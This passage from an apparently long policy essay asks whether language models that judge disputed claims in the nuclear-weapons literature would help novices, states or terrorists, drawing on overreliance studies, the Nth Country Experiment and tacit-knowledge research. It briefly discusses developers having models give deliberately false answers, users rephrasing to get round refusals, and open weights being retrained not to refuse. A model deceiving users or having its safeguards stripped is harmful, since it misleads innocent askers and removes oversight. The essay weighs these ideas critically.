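The form of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources would probably be a poorer safeguard in the nuclear literature, because a chatbot that gives the number of Herons as 120 can cite forty real pages in support.

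People tend to rely on confidently worded answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures the risk by multiplying how often people rely on such answers by how often the answers are wrong. It reports that this risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, so tests conducted only in English may underestimate the problem.

Even when a model recognises a false claim, the user may not take in the correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rated false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Each reply answered a student who had mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or study material. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and any objection took up only two or three. After replies that rejected the statement outright, English speakers called it inaccurate in 47%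 of ratings and German speakers in 44%. After replies that objected only indirectly, the figure was about 29% for both groups.

Chinese speakers reacted differently, with only replies that first agreed with the statement and then objected indirectly shifting their ratings significantly. The participants were paid crowdworkers rather than students, and the groups differed in education, so the comparison between languages is uncertain. But the low figures in English and German show that a model can sort a claim correctly without passing its judgement on to the reader.

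In tests, models were less likely to object to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. A novice who quotes a respected history of the bomb may therefore get fewer objections than one who quotes a forum post, even if both contain the same mistake. Starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute" made them object more often, but they then objected to some true statements as well.

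Training users is another possible remedy. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report that earlier attempts to teach people where a model tends to fail hadn't fully succeeded, though they think better methods could. But a teacher would need a list of where the model fails, and nobody can publish one for disputed claims about warheads.

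Zhang and colleagues found a more favourable effect on confidence. Their novices were overconfident with or without a model, but when they said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. The models made novices more confident, and some of the extra confidence was justified. Most of the novices with models also tried to verify the answers. Yet on several sets of questions, models alone scored higher than the novices using them, in one case by 49% to 25%. The novices may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers.

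### A laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether models help novices with practical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks, which is no detectable difference. People with models did get further on many of the intermediate steps. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and the researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a model's high exam score means a large benefit to novices, although so few people finished that it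 could have missed a sizeable effect, and models have improved since. Its findings also transfer only in part to nuclear weapons. Participants had a laboratory that supplied equipment and materials, and they could try again as often as they liked and learn from their failures. A novice reading about warheads has no such laboratory, and many of the disputed claims have no published answer that could correct a mistake.

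### Trained physicists without a model

People with enough training can check many claims themselves. The Nth Country Experiment tested whether such training would let a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons design one from unclassified information. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

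The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has collected what officials have released. Three physicists with recent doctorates took part: David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden. Selden joined later and continued after Pipkorn left. According to a State Department notice from the time, they worked part-time and arrived at a workable design in about three years.

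The laboratory took care not to help Dobson and Selden judge their sources. They had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have given something away. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at the laboratory, when James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who edited their report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

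This is strong evidence that the errors and gaps in the literature of the 1960s didn't stop able physicists. It is much weaker evidence about novices. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, pointing out that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also had the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support.

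The released report doesn't show how the physicists told good claims from bad ones, because censors removed the main conclusions, the bibliography, the chronology and every discussion of the publications they consulted. Readers can't tell how often those publications disagreed, how many false claims the physicists believed at first, or how they discovered their mistakes. One appendix discusses possible leaks that they noticed at the laboratory and in the literature, but censors removed those details too. If a leak helped them choose, they achieved less by judgement alone than the experiment suggests.

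Frank judged the design as an expert, but nobody built the device, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the three could have turned the design into a weapon. A model that sorted claims as well as they did might have saved them some of the three years. By the laboratory's account, they succeeded without one, so it couldn't have made the difference between failure and success.

A state programme has more ways to find mistakes than three physicists with a library. It can employ specialists in many fields, measure what the literature leaves uncertain, and run tests. For the ten choices, it probably belongs near the bottom row of the table, where better sorting saves some effort but changes the final result least. That saving could still matter, since a government might pay a lot to avoid a year of unnecessary work.

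### Material as the barrier

The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a weapon needs, the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. OpenAI and xAI gave similar reasons for expecting little danger from their models. The Nth Country report supports this view. It puts the design work at three person-years, while C. R. Henry's appendix on costs estimates $60 million in 1960s money for the plants to produce the material, and about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred.

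One reply is that knowledge can still matter even if material is the bigger obstacle. If a project needs several unlikely things and they are independent, making one of them ten times as likely makes success ten times as likely, however hard the others remain. Even the National Security Archive accepts that information about weapon design deserves special protection.

But access to material and access to knowledge are related. A government that can build the plants can also hire physicists to check claims. The untrained person who would gain most from a model's judgement is also among the least likely to obtain any material. This is probably the best reason to expect that good sorting would change little for most novices.

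The worrying exception is a group that steals or buys material instead of building an industry to make it. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could develop a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources." Such a group wouldn't be made up entirely of novices, but if it had little time and few experts, a model that could reliably settle disputed claims might help it more than it would help a state.

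### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A second view is that the scarce ingredient is tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that knowledge people carry in themselves rather than in words, equations or diagrams is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. They define the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and transfer impersonally (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Language models learn mainly from explicit knowledge.

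The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that physicists in the Manhattan Project had expected the main difficulty to be making enough fissile material. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a novice whose model sorted every published claim perfectly would still lack much of what a builder needs to know.

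Dennis (2013) takes a more moderate position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal. He thinks a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but probably doesn't stop. His best example is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, which is more than a perfect sorter of documents would provide, yet their first two tests failed. But their designs were quite unlike those of Los Alamos, so inexperience may not have been the only reason for the failures.

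The Nth Country Experiment seems to be limited evidence against the stronger versions of this view. Its physicists had never worked on weapons, but it shows only that they could manage the design, a small part of the work that occupied thousands of people at Los Alamos. They also had tacit knowledge of another kind, since a doctorate in physics teaches people to recognise a bad approximation or a suspicious result.

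Tacit knowledge doesn't have to stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a DNA-copying method that at first depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into commercial machines. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, adds that people can always dispute what this knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that their positions follow their social interests. For instance, a weapons laboratory that wants funding for the next generation of designers has a reason to stress how hard designers are to replace.

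Judging claims may be partly a tacit skill. According to Dennis, an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a capable weapon designer with what designers call judgment, the ability to assess the effects of seemingly minor changes. Choosing well between two published accounts of a component may take the same ability. If so, a model that sorted design claims well would have some of the knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found only in people. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do this.

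### Whether errors protect the public

Errors in the open literature may protect the public by wasting the time of people who try to use it. Judge Warren reasoned similarly when he worried that Morland's article would help a country avoid "blind alleys", and the CIA relied on the same idea when it gave Iran flawed plans.

An error offers protection only if it concerns something that a builder needs to know and wouldn't discover in time, so the false story about Stimson's honeymoon offers none. Mistakes that a physicist can catch with a calculation offer little protection against physicists, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that other errors didn't offer enough. Errors probably do hold back novices, but novices also lack material and practical skill, so removing the errors would make little difference to most of them.

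The amount of protection also depends on how many separate choices a reader has to make. A reader who is right 60% of the time on each choice has a 0.6% chance of getting ten choices right and a 22% chance of getting three right. A model that raised the reader's accuracy to 82% would increase the chance of getting three right to 55%. Only people with clearances can estimate how many independent errors a novice would have to avoid, and the no-comment policy forbids them to say.

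The protection that errors in the open literature provide is accidental, except for a few deliberate forgeries, and no one without access to classified information could tell if it disappeared. Some errors might also make matters worse. If a book wrongly describes a dangerous material as safe to handle, a novice who believes it could hurt other people without getting any closer to a weapon.

The red mercury hoax diverted money and attention that the Islamic State might have spent on something real, but it also supported a criminal trade. Buyers kept looking for the substance after scientists had refuted the claims about it. Correcting an error therefore doesn't necessarily remove whatever protection it gave, because the people it misleads may not read or believe the correction.

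### Leaving errors alone or adding to them

A developer who accepts that errors in the literature are protective could let a model repeat the common version of a disputed claim without comment, or have it say that published accounts differ and none is confirmed. Both replies withhold the model's judgement from a would-be builder. Since the second is true and the first gives everyone else a false impression of certainty, there seems to be no good reason to prefer the first.

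Zhang and colleagues write that refusing to answer dangerous questions is often less effective than giving plausible but wrong or misleading answers. A user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but a false answer can send them confidently in the wrong direction. Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong advice about four times in five, which makes this believable. But Zhang and colleagues' main results don't compare refusals with misleading answers, so the claim is closer to a suggestion than a finding.

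A developer would have to know the right answer to mislead users reliably. A model without access to the secret record that invented a wrong answer to a disputed question might give the true one by accident. The developer could instead have the model reject whichever account it judged more likely. But if its judgement was right 82% of the time, its answers would be wrong 82% of the time, and a user who realised this could reverse them. Only answers unrelated to the model's judgement would conceal that judgement completely. Saying that accounts differ would conceal it just as well, without deceiving anyone.

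Users can also compare models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants with access to models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. If one company's model gave false answers and its competitors' models didn't, careful users would notice the discrepancy, and the false answers would mislead mainly careless users. All the companies could agree to give the same false answers, but they would need a shared list, and anyone who obtained it could rule those answers out.

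False answers would also harm people who ask for harmless reasons. In the earlier example of 100,000 harmless and 20 harmful conversations, a model that gave everyone the same false answers would mislead 5,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. Some would repeat the falsehoods in articles and on websites, and later models would learn from those. A developer could restrict false answers to conversations flagged by a classifier, but the classifier would also flag some students and historians. They would not know that the model had refused to help them.

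### Historians, journalists and analysts

Most of what historians want to know about nuclear weapons is of little use to a builder, such as who made a decision, when a test took place or how many warheads existed in a given year. If a model corrects 31,225 warheads to 31,255, or points out that Stimson didn't honeymoon in Kyoto, it improves the historical record without helping anyone build a weapon. The case for leaving protective errors uncorrected doesn't apply to mistakes like these.

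The conflict is sharper for people who study the weapons themselves. Coster-Mullen spent years working out the layout of the first atomic bombs, and a model that could judge such claims would have helped him greatly. A rule that models must not choose between accounts of a component would hurt researchers like him the most. They would lose an answer they couldn't have verified anyway, but they would still have the photographs, documents and interviews, and could publish their reasoning for others to check.

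Journalists usually have less time to check claims, and their mistakes reach more people, as happened with press coverage of red mercury. If a reporter repeated a deliberate falsehood from a chatbot, other writers would cite the newspaper, a named and apparently respectable source, rather than the chatbot.

For arms-control analysts, the main risk is to the public's ability to check what governments say. An analyst's own estimate let Kristensen catch Cook's slip. If analysts stopped making such estimates and relied on models that left wrong numbers uncorrected or added new ones, fewer people would notice the next official mistake, and citizens would have to debate treaties and budgets with less reliable figures.

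Researchers lose a lot when a model spreads falsehoods and fairly little when it declines to choose between accounts of how a component worked. A developer can therefore protect most of the model's value to researchers by having it correct settled history freely and be open about what remains disputed.

### Who receives the judgement

A refusal leaves a model's judgement intact and only changes who can get it. Cautious users tend to accept the refusal, while determined ones rephrase the question or switch to another model. Of the people who used models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 89.6% gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This figure is based on their written accounts of using mid-2025 models for biology, and some of them had tested models before, so it may not hold for current models or nuclear questions. If refusals on weapons questions were equally easy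 to avoid, they would hinder a rule-abiding historian more than a persistent novice.

The company that runs a chatbot can improve its safeguards, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It loses this control when it releases a model openly. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the weights, run the model without the company's filters, and train it not to refuse requests. The company can't recall the weights if someone later discovers that the model is good at telling true weapons claims from false ones.

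An open model also reveals more than a chatbot does, because its users can read the probability it assigns to each answer and ask it the same question thousands of times without anyone watching. This helps people who know how to interpret the numbers, but most novices don't.

A state programme whose own experiments had already settled some of the disputed claims could test the model on those and learn how far to trust it on the others. A novice would have no such results to test the model against.
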